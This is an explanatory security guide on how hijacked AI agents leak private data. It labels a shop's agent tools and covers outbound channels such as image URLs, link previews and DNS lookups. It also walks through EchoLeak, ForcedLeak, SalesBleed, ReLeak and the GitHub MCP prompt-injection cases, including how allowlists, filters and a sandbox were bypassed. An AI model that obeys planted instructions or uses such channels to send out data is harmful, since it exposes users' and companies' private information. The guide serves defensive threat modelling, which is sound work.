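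The advice to use a test database has two weaknesses. Supabase says many users of its server develop directly on production databases, so the people most at risk are the least likely to follow the advice. Test databases can also contain real data. *Smart AI Agents and Data Security* (way0utwest, 2026), a column by the database specialist Steve Jones, includes production data in less secure systems among the things an agent might come across. A reviewer should check what the test database contains before leaving off the P.

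For the shop, following this advice would mean not building the agent, because the agent can't use invented orders to answer a customer's question about a late parcel. The shop can narrow the agent's role and limit where its messages go, but the database tool will still give the agent access to private data.

### What the results unlock

The table in the demonstration held integration tokens, which let one piece of software connect to another. A token generally works for whoever has it, so an attacker who obtains one can connect directly to the other service, where none of the agent's restrictions apply.

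If an application stores unused password-reset links in readable form, a single row can be enough to take over an account. The number of leaked rows is therefore a poor measure of harm, since one reset link for an administrator's account may be more useful to an attacker than ten thousand order totals. AWS warns that superuser roles can read the internal tables where PostgreSQL keeps credentials, which is another reason not to give an agent such a role.

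The shop can deny the agent access to columns like these, and it can store only hashes of reset codes, so the application can check a code without keeping a usable copy. It has less control over free text. Customers sometimes paste passwords or card numbers into support tickets, and column permissions can't separate those from the rest of the message.

### When harmless fields become sensitive together

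Reviewers often label data column by column. This misses aggregation, where pieces of information that are harmless apart become sensitive together. The shop might have one table linking customer numbers to products and another linking them to names. The first doesn't identify anyone, and the second reveals little beyond who has an account. A query that joins them shows who bought a blood-glucose meter, and therefore that someone in that person's household probably has diabetes.

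Removing names doesn't always help. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle put the figure at about 63% in 2006. Either is high, and simple arithmetic shows why. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If a postcode area has 10,000 people spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

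(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84.

Restricting the tool to counts and sums does not fully protect individual records either. Suppose one query shows that 52 customers in a town received £4,310 in refunds. A second query leaves out customers who joined on 3 May and returns 51 customers and £4,190. The customer who joined that day therefore received £120. Neither result reveals this on its own. An agent can run hundreds of such queries in a session, perhaps during an honest investigation.

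The safest rule is to label the database tool by the most sensitive fact anyone could work out from everything its role can reach. The agent's other tools matter too, because the agent can combine query results with a wiki page or an email in the same context. If the reviewer isn't sure what a combination would reveal, the database tool should get the label P.

### Labelling the shop's database tool

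The checklist below turns these points into questions for whoever administers the database. The answers assume the shop has set up a separate PostgreSQL role for the agent.

| Question | Answer for the support agent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Which role does the tool use, and do row policies apply to it? | A role that can read three tables. The shop has written no row policies, because staff may ask about any customer. | P |
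| What is the most sensitive fact that a query could reveal, including through joins and totals? | What a named customer bought, and where they live. | P |
| Do any fields unlock something else? | There are no token columns, but customers may have pasted passwords into tickets. | P, with greater harm |
| Who can put text into the fields? | Customers write the tickets. | U |
| What stops the tool from writing? | The role has no write privileges, whatever the MCP server lets through. | No O from writes |
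| Can a query contact another system? | The shop has installed no extensions that do this, and the firewall blocks outgoing connections. | No O from the network |

The tool is labelled both P and U. Dropping the tickets table would remove most of the untrusted text but not all, because customers also type their own names and delivery instructions, and either field may be long enough to hold a sentence addressed to the agent. The two "no O" answers are the most likely to change. A database administrator could change them by installing an extension for an unrelated project, and the agent's list of tools would stay the same.

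## Outbound channels: every way data can leave

The labels on the shop's database tool show what the agent could leak, but the shop also needs to know how the data could get out. Data can leave through an agent's replies as well as through tools that send something. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers got company data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, through an image in one of its replies. Copilot could not send email on its own, so checking its tool list in early 2025 for anything that sends data would have missed this channel.

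An outbound channel, labelled O, is any action with an effect that can be observed by someone not cleared for the private data. The label depends on who can see the effect, not on the tool's name. A "send alert" tool that only flashes a lamp in the shop's own warehouse doesn't get an O, but a "create event" tool does if the calendar emails an invitation to everyone on the guest list. An action also counts if other software carries it out, as when the model includes an image in its reply and the browser fetches it, even though the agent never called a tool.

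The ticket-reply tool gets an O even though customers may see their own orders, because a reply could contain somebody else's.

### From emails to domain-name lookups

Calendar invitations are easier to overlook than email or chat messages, but they can send data out just as an email can. The agent chooses the guests and can put a long text in the description field.

The company usually decides in advance who can see its public posts, code repositories and support tickets, so an agent can leak data through them without choosing a recipient. Coding agents have leaked customer screenshots this way by putting them in public repositories. A reviewer can also mistake a support ticket for an internal channel, because staff see it inside an internal system even though the customer receives every reply.

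Data can also leave through a record that the agent writes and an outsider reads later, as the tokens did in the Supabase demonstration. In a shop, this might be a delivery note shown on the customer's order page. Nothing crosses the company's network boundary when the agent writes the note, so monitoring outgoing traffic reveals nothing unusual.

The address in a web request can carry data to the site's owner, just as it can when a database fetches a URL. A tool that can open any address can therefore send text to anyone who runs a website. This channel is less obvious because people think of fetching a page as reading.

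*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a demonstration of this called ShadowLeak. A crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which was connected to a Gmail account, to look for sensitive messages and then visit a URL containing what it had found. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its computers might have no record of it.

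Images and links in a reply can also carry data out in their addresses, even if the agent has no web tool. Many chat windows display formatted text, and when a reply includes an image, the browser fetches it immediately, which sends the data to the server at that address. A link sends the data only if the user clicks it. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces the image technique to Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration against a Bing agent.

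A link preview is the small title and picture that a chat service shows under a link. To make one, the service's own servers typically fetch the linked page. A message in an internal channel can therefore cause a request to an outside site, and the company's firewall can't block that request because it never passes through the company's network.

Domain-name lookups are the hardest outbound channel to notice. Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to find the site's numerical address by sending the site's name to a name server, which may forward the request until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. If part of the name contains data, whoever runs that last server can read it. The data can therefore get out even if a firewall then blocks the connection to the website.

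Some outbound channels are built into the agent, so they never appear on the list of tools a company adds. Lee, Kim and colleagues examined eight coding agents in *Takedown* (2025) and found 15 security issues, some of them in built-in tools and features that are often overlooked. In four of the agents, they could take data from anywhere on the user's machine without the user's approval.

### Four questions for each channel

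A bare O says little about how dangerous a channel is. The reviewer should also record who picks the recipient, who can read the result, how much data fits, and whether a person sees it before it goes. These are typical answers:

| Channel | Who picks the recipient | Who can read the result | How much fits in one action | Does a person see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, chat message or invitation | Usually the model | The recipients and anyone they forward it to | Pages of text, often with files | Only if the application asks for approval |
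| Public post, repository or ticket | Usually the company | Anyone, or the customer on the ticket | Pages of text, often with files | Only if the application asks for approval |
| Record an outsider can read | Whoever set the record's permissions | Anyone with access to the record | Whatever the field holds | Rarely |
| Web request | The model | The site's owner | Thousands of characters | Rarely |
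| Image in a reply | The model | The owner of the image's address | Thousands of characters | No, the browser fetches it as the reply appears |
| Link preview | The model, by choosing the link | The linked site's owner | Thousands of characters | Only if someone checks the message |
| Domain-name lookup | The model, by choosing the name | Whoever runs the domain's name server | Under 253 characters | No |

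Who chooses the recipient matters most when defending against an attacker. If the model chooses, an attacker can plant instructions that name their own address. If the company has fixed the destination, the attacker needs some way to read what is sent there. Fixing the destination doesn't help when it is public. A message to the shop's status channel leaked 38 customers' details, although nobody could have changed where it went.

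Limiting an agent to small channels protects data less than it seems to. If each of those 38 rows takes about 60 characters, the list comes to 2,280 characters. The technical standard for web requests recommends that software handle addresses of at least 8,000 characters, so one request could carry the whole list. A domain lookup carries less, because a domain name can have at most 253 characters and the attacker's own domain uses up some of them. At 200 characters of data per lookup, the list would need 12 lookups, or somewhat more because domain names allow few symbols, and an agent can make that many in seconds.

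Someone who approves "fetch parcel status" may not look at the end of a long URL. When a reply contains an image, the user only sees the text at about the moment the browser sends the request.

### Guests, templates and search engines

Workplace chat services often let a company invite freelancers or suppliers into a channel. A tool that posts to the shop's "internal" refunds channel gets an O if the channel includes even one such guest, or employees who aren't allowed to see customer data. Membership changes after the review, so the shop should either label the channel by who could join it or have software check the members before each post. A post can trigger link previews even in a channel with no outsiders.

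An internal message can also lead to a leak even if it contains no private data. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that attackers could make an agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform post phishing messages to Slack. Employees would probably trust a link from their company's own agent more than one in a stranger's email.

A public channel with a fixed template is difficult for the opposite reason. Suppose the shop replaces free-text status posts with one sentence in which the agent can fill in only the number of affected orders, from 0 to 9,999. Everyone can read the post, but it can't contain a name or an email address. It can still carry a little information, because a choice among 10,000 numbers is worth

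log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits.

A six-digit password-reset code has a million possibilities, or about 19.9 bits, so two posts could carry one in principle, and the channel strictly keeps its O. If an ordinary program counts the orders and fills in the number, the agent no longer controls the content and can't hide a reset code in it. The shop could then reasonably treat the channel as closed, unless it added a field for "additional details" that the agent could fill in.

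A query to an outside search engine goes to a provider the shop chose, and that provider can read it, though an attacker usually can't. If the agent searches for a customer's name and street to find out why a parcel is late, it has given both to the provider. The search tool gets an O unless the shop has cleared the provider to handle customer data, for example in a contract. The shop must make the same decision about the company that runs its model, because that company receives the entire context. Many search tools also open the pages they find, and each page opened is another web request.

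### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details became public on 11 June. The team's head described the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

The attacker sends an email to someone at a company that uses Copilot. The employee doesn't need to open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot searches the mailbox, files and chats for relevant material. If Copilot retrieves the attacker's email, the instructions inside lead it to put the most sensitive information in its context into an image address in its reply. The browser fetches the image when it displays the reply, which sends the address and the information in it to the attacker.

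Microsoft had three defences against this, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier should have caught the planted instructions, but the email read like instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it missed some ways of writing them. The last defence was the page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. That list included part of Microsoft Teams, whose link-preview service would fetch any outside address included in a request. The browser therefore contacted only a permitted Microsoft domain, and Microsoft's server passed the data on.

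Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that the team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison called the technique an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

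A review of Copilot's tools would have found several sources of private data and no tool that could send data out. Data could leave through the chat window, which nobody would list as a tool, together with a preview service that belonged to a different product.

### ForcedLeak, 2025

Three months later, Noma Security published a similar attack on Agentforce. The attacker started with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's public website and saves each enquiry in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, enough for several thousand words of instructions.

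When an employee asked the agent to process new enquiries, the agent also followed the instructions in the attacker's entry. It looked up other customers' data in the CRM and sent it out in an image request. Salesforce, like Microsoft, had a list of trusted domains, but one of them had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). Because the domain was still on the list, whoever bought it could receive the data.

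Salesforce secured the domain again and released patches that stop its agents from sending output to URLs outside a trusted list. Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and predicted more similar attacks on popular agents.

The tool list would have shown an agent that reads and updates the CRM. A reviewer who knew that replies could contain images might have added the chat window as an outbound channel, then checked the list of domains and found only approved names. The reviewer would have found the problem only by checking who owned each domain that day. A safe entry could become dangerous without anyone changing a setting, so a review triggered only by configuration changes would also have missed it.

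After ForcedLeak, Zenity predicted that image rendering and the abuse of trusted sites would keep resurfacing. Zenity has a product to sell, but attacks disclosed over the next year supported its prediction. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* reports that Capsule Security's findings of leaks through public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio became public in April 2026, and that both vendors issued patches. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on Copilot that needed one click from the user. TechRadar explains that the attack got around the content security policy by having Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetch an outside address. Bing had been on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published a year earlier.

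### SalesBleed, 2026

According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), Zenity's researchers found the next Agentforce flaws and reported them in June 2026. Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August, and Zenity published the details on 24 September.

SalesBleed started with the same kind of public form as ForcedLeak. The attacker never logged in to Salesforce, and nobody at the victim company had to click on anything. The attacker submitted an enquiry containing instructions to look up companies' names and deal sizes, which went into the CRM and was later processed by the agent. The researchers say they could have requested any data the agent's record-query tool could reach, which in a typical setup includes accounts and contacts.

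This time the data left through domain-name lookups. The technique got past the Trusted URLs control, which Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak. That control removes untrusted addresses from the agent's output, so it works only if it detects every address that other software will act on. Salesforce closed this route by fixing the gap in the control.

A reviewer working from a tool list would have seen a record-query tool and perhaps noted that the chat window could show links and images. Tool lists don't include domain name lookups, because nearly every networked program makes them. A reviewer who knew about ForcedLeak could easily have considered the agent safe, since the vendor had fixed that problem with a purpose-built control.

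### ReLeak, 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 3 December 2026) describes three more attacks on Copilot from the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs. All three began with an email that the victim never had to open, and each took the data out by a different route.

In one attack, Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing sent the data to the attacker's server by fetching that address. Varonis had described a similar use of Bing in June, although that attack needed a click. Cato reported the three flaws it found between 29 July and 20 August, so researchers had found a new route through Bing within about ten weeks.

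Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's cloud storage. The planted instructions made Copilot save a document with private data embedded in a link. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and sent the data out. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee reading the whole conversation would have seen a file saved to internal storage and no outgoing message.

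The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes, but the researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Antipov adds that agents built with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affects those agents.

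Microsoft fixed the interpreter on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against planted instructions blocked none of the three attacks, and that the researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

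A tool list would have included the code interpreter and the ability to create files, but the reviewer would probably have mislabelled them. "Create document" looks like an internal write, and a careful reviewer who read Microsoft's documentation would have written "no network access" beside the interpreter. When a label depends on a vendor's promise of isolation, the reviewer should record that and, where possible, test whether the tool can reach an outside server.

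Cato's researchers also used AI agents, which wrote test scenarios, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Finding a route like the file-based one used to take a patient specialist. Companies should expect attackers to use agents too, so the inventory should include even channels that seem too obscure for anyone to find.

### What an address allowlist can and cannot do

An address allowlist names the sites that software may contact and blocks the rest. It is a sensible control, since without one the EchoLeak attackers could have used any server. But these cases show several reasons to keep the O on a channel even when an allowlist covers it.

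A service on the allowlist may fetch other addresses on request, as Teams did in 2025 and Bing did twice in 2026. The allowlist checks where the browser sends its request, but it can't control where the service then sends its own. The reviewer therefore has to know what each listed service can do, including obscure features its vendor may have forgotten.

A permitted domain may also let outsiders host their own content. The list in Ravia had about thirty entries, many of which allowed every subdomain of a site. One covered all of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, where an attacker can also open an account. The researchers first got past the policy using their own SharePoint site, but this required the victim to accept an invitation. They kept looking until they found the Teams route, which didn't require the victim to accept one.

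Allowlisted domains can also change owners, as the $5 domain showed. An allowlist that searches the agent's output for addresses can miss some, as Microsoft's link filter did in 2025 and Salesforce's control did in 2026.

A short list of exact addresses is much safer than a long list with wildcards. For each entry, the shop can check who owns the domain, when the registration expires, whether outsiders can put pages there, and whether the service will fetch an address that someone else supplies. If the last two answers are no, the allowlist narrows who can read the result. The reviewer should note this next to the O label but keep the label.

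### The shop's own channels

Five of the support agent's ten tools are labelled O. Email, ticket reply and status post are obvious outbound channels. Calendar invitation qualifies because the agent can invite any email address and write a long description. Web fetch qualifies because the owner of any site the agent visits can read the requested URL. The shop uses web fetch to track parcels, so it would lose little by restricting the tool to an allowlist of three or four couriers' sites.

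The database query tool still has no O, and neither does wiki search if the shop runs the wiki itself and outsiders can't see the search logs. When the agent reads the inbox, some mail software sends read receipts or loads the images in a message, and either tells the sender that someone has opened it. The sender wrote the image's address, so it can't contain anything from the agent's context, but the shop should switch both features off anyway. The clock and the calculator are harmless if they run on the shop's own servers. If an outside company provides the calculator, that company sees every calculation, including customers' order totals.

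The shop also needs an eleventh entry, for the window where staff read the agent's replies. The supplier's documentation may not cover whether that window loads images from outside addresses, but a developer can check in a few minutes with a test image on a server the shop controls. If the window does load them, the agent could leak the customers table even if the shop removed all five tools marked O.

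## When a hijacked agent can steal data: the three-condition rule

The shop's agent can read private data, and five of its tools can send something out. To steal data, an attacker also needs to influence what the agent does, which is possible if the agent reads untrusted content. Willison described this combination of private data access, untrusted content and external communication in June 2025 as the "lethal trifecta". The three conditions correspond to the labels P, U and O, and all of them must be present in one session.

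The rule is about theft, so it doesn't cover accidents such as the double-charge post.

### The argument and its premises

Written out as steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A language model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions in the material it reads.
2. The agent reads material that an attacker wrote.
3. In the same session, the agent can reach private data.
4. The agent can also do something whose effect the attacker can see.
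5. The attacker can therefore get the data.

Meeting all three conditions means only that theft is possible. An agent could meet them for years without any data being stolen, because nobody tried or because the model ignored the attackers' instructions. Reviewers can use the rule to identify which agents need a stronger barrier than the model's own judgement.

Premises 3 and 4 are facts about the agent's tools, and the shop can check them with the P and O labels. The outbound channel must also reach the attacker, as a ticket reply does when the attacker opened the ticket.

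Premise 2 is easy for an attacker to meet when the agent reads a public mailbox. As Willison puts it, "an attacker can literally email your LLM and tell it what to do". SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that detections of planted instructions by the security company Check Point rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Detections don't measure successful thefts, and Check Point sells protection, but anyone running a busy support mailbox should expect attempts.

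Willison lists 17 products and features that researchers had shown to be vulnerable between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which addressed premise 4 but left premise 1 unchanged. People who combine tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid combining the three conditions entirely.

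### Do newer models still fall for it?

The most serious objection is to premise 1. Models have improved a great deal since June 2025, so a rule that assumes they are easily tricked could go out of date.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

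Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to the shop would know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a per-attempt rate can also make a model look safer than it is. Contestants broke Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Repeated attempts matter a lot. In a separate benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one strong attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred would have succeeded with probability

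1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99.

The lower observed figure suggests that almost all attacks fail in some situations but succeed quickly in others. A company can't easily tell in advance which kind of situation its own agent is in.

Since then the best models have become much harder to hijack. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a comparable figure of 0.43% for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of planted instructions.

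Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the human contest. They replaced the humans with 16 cooperating AI agents, which could make up to 320 attempts per scenario and learn from each one. In the same month, the security company PromptArmor published PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Four models appear in both sets of results:

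| Model | Attacks that succeeded in PromptArmor's office tasks | Scenarios broken within 150 adaptive attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | 99% | 99% |

The adaptive figures probably overstate the danger to a typical company. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. Their attacks asked for harmless but irrelevant tool calls, and a model that makes such a call might still refuse to email out a customer list. Against Gemini 4 Argon, attackers built on three open-weight models (which anyone can download) broke about 0 to 3% of scenarios in 150 attempts. The 13% came from using Argon to attack itself, without the safety classifiers that would normally restrict it.

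That last result also calls for caution, because a model that withstands this year's attackers may not withstand next year's. Defences separate from the model have failed in this way. According to Kurakin and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve of them with attacks adapted to each one, which raised attack success rates from almost 0% to over 90%.

Newer models aren't always safer, either. In PromptArmor's tests, OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but Moonshot's rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 10.0% and Grok 4.5 at 91.4%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, though it is hard to see how that would explain the differences between models.

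Small models are more vulnerable to hijacking. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks hidden in documents succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 (2% when the aim was to extract data) and more than 83% of the time, on average, against three small open-weight models. The shop could lose most of its protection by switching to a cheaper model, even if its tools stayed the same, so the threat model should record which model the agent runs on.

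The objection is therefore partly right. Most attempts against the best models now fail, and a casual attacker may well give up. But the argument holds as long as the model sometimes fails, because an attacker can keep trying and each attempt takes only an email. Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. No model in these tests comes close by itself to the stricter standard he quotes from a paper on agent design, which requires developers to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it.

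### What counts as untrusted content

Untrusted content is any material reaching the agent that someone outside the organisation's control could have written. It remains untrusted even if the person or system that delivered it is honest.

Suppose a colleague forwards a stranger's complaint to the support mailbox and adds, "Can you deal with this?" The mail server can confirm that the colleague sent the email, but the model also reads the stranger's text. If the shop treated all mail from company addresses as trusted, the complaint would not be labelled U. The shop should label the whole inbox tool U unless software removes quoted text and attachments, which is difficult to do reliably.

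A database row from a web form gets a U for the same reason, however many internal systems it has passed through. The attacks on Salesforce's agents started with rows like this. Copying the text into a staff report or having another model summarise it doesn't remove the label, because the copy or summary can repeat an instruction. A number that ordinary code calculates from the rows, such as how many tickets arrived today, is much safer because it can't contain a written instruction.

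A tool's description is easier to miss. The model receives it at the start of the session, so a tool can influence the agent without being called. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a user had connected an agent to WhatsApp and to a server that offered a random fact of the day. After a while, the second server changed its tool's description to include instructions about the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, and the agent sent the user's message history to an attacker's number. A shop that installs a tool from outside should save the description it reviewed and block the tool if the description changes.

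Reputable suppliers can also send agents instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud started returning error messages with requests for his AI agent to provide his login name, his public IP address, the agent's instructions and the tools it was allowed to use. The developer checked that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain.

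Alibaba confirmed that it had sent such messages, described them as a defence against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The Hacker News points out that a valid certificate shows where a response came from but doesn't show that its instructions are safe to follow. The shop may trust its cloud provider to store its data, but it doesn't control the provider, so the provider's responses are untrusted content. A reviewer should keep the U but could note that the risk is lower than with a public form.

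On the shop's list, the database query, inbox reading and web fetch tools all get a U. Wiki search also gets one if freelancers can edit the wiki or if staff paste customers' emails into it, which happens in many companies. The clock and calculator don't get one, as long as the shop wrote both the tools and their descriptions.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public or private repositories. In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server could leak data from private repositories into a public one. The demonstration account had a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories.

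Anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers opened one that contained instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

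The application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. However, Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. There was also no bug for GitHub to fix, because the server did what an authorised user's agent had asked. Each condition came from an ordinary feature, and removing any one of them would have prevented this theft:

| Condition | What met it | How to remove it | What would have happened |
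|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content (U) | The issue, which anyone could open | Show the agent only issues written by the project's members | The planted instructions never reach the model, but the agent can't help with bug reports from the public. |
| Private data (P) | The private repositories, which the agent's access token covered | Give the agent a token for the public repository only | The agent may follow the instructions, but it has nothing private to fetch. |
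| Outbound channel (O) | Pull requests on the public repository | Remove the agent's permission to write to public repositories | The agent may still read private data, but it can't publish the data through GitHub or propose fixes. |

Limiting the token looks like the best choice here, since the owner only wanted help with the Pacman game. A commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* argued that this was the real lesson, because GitHub lets users create a token for a single repository, and anyone who gives an agent a broader one should expect it to use everything the token allows. That criticism of this setup is fair, but it helps less when a developer works with both public and private code, because changing tokens for every task is tedious and people will be tempted to create one that covers everything.

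For that situation, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model compares each call with the earlier ones and blocks any call to a different repository. The agent keeps all its abilities but can't combine the public issue with the private code. The rule covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that also had email would need another rule.

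In August 2025, GitHub announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The check is useful because a stolen token can open other systems, but it probably would not have stopped the demonstration, since a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like a credential.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, defines three properties:

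- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to check them.

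That leaves three permitted pairs, and Meta gives an imaginary agent for each:

| Pair | Example | How the developers control the missing property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment. The agent opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has put together itself. |
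| A and C | A research assistant that browses any website and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information. |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Software filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and people review text that the filter has wrongly blocked. |

The travel example bans URLs that the agent makes up itself, which deals with the data a web request can carry in its URL. The control for B and C is harder to get right. For an email assistant, Meta suggests processing messages only from trustworthy senders such as close friends, but a close friend can forward a stranger's email. The coding agent's filter is better because it checks who wrote the text.

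An agent can sometimes change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C and browses the internet without access to anything private. Software then switches off its communication and gives it access to internal systems. The agent now has B, and it still has A because the web pages remain in its context. If one of those pages contained an attacker's instructions, the agent might follow them and collect private data, but it would have no way to send the data out.

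The switch has to be one-way, because restoring communication later in the session would give the agent all three properties. An agent that starts with private data also can't move to A and C by losing access to the database, because it still has whatever it has already read. Switching off communication must close every outbound channel, including images in the agent's replies.

The session limit can fail if anything persists between sessions. Suppose a hijacked research agent saves a note to a shared memory, and the next day an agent with B and C reads it as trusted company text. Each session had only two properties, but the attacker's instructions have reached an agent that can read and send private data. A commentator on *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, which Meta's definition doesn't specify. The safe approach is to treat saved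 notes as U if the agent had read anything untrusted before writing them.

Meta acknowledges the rule's limits. It doesn't protect against spam, excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and a hijacked agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information. A person may also approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, and says some popular uses won't fit it easily, including background work where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

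### Where the two rules disagree

Meta credits Willison's trifecta as an inspiration for its rule, which is broader because B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and C includes changing state as well as communicating. Any agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions also has A, B and C, but the reverse isn't true.

Suppose an agent files incoming email attachments in the shop's internal archive and deletes old ones. The agent can't send anything and no outsider can see the archive, so it has no O, and under Willison's rule it can't leak the archive to an attacker. Under Meta's rule it has all three properties and needs supervision, because a planted instruction could make it delete the archive. Both results are correct, because Willison's rule covers data theft and Meta's also covers other damage.

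Willison welcomed Meta's rule but disagreed with its diagram, which marked the overlap of A and C as "safe". In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, his November 2025 post on the rule, he objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. But he recognized that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule's name.

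One of the rule's authors agreed in an online discussion that "safe" was the wrong label, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The author described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. The author added that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can make changes only where they matter little, such as in a sandbox.

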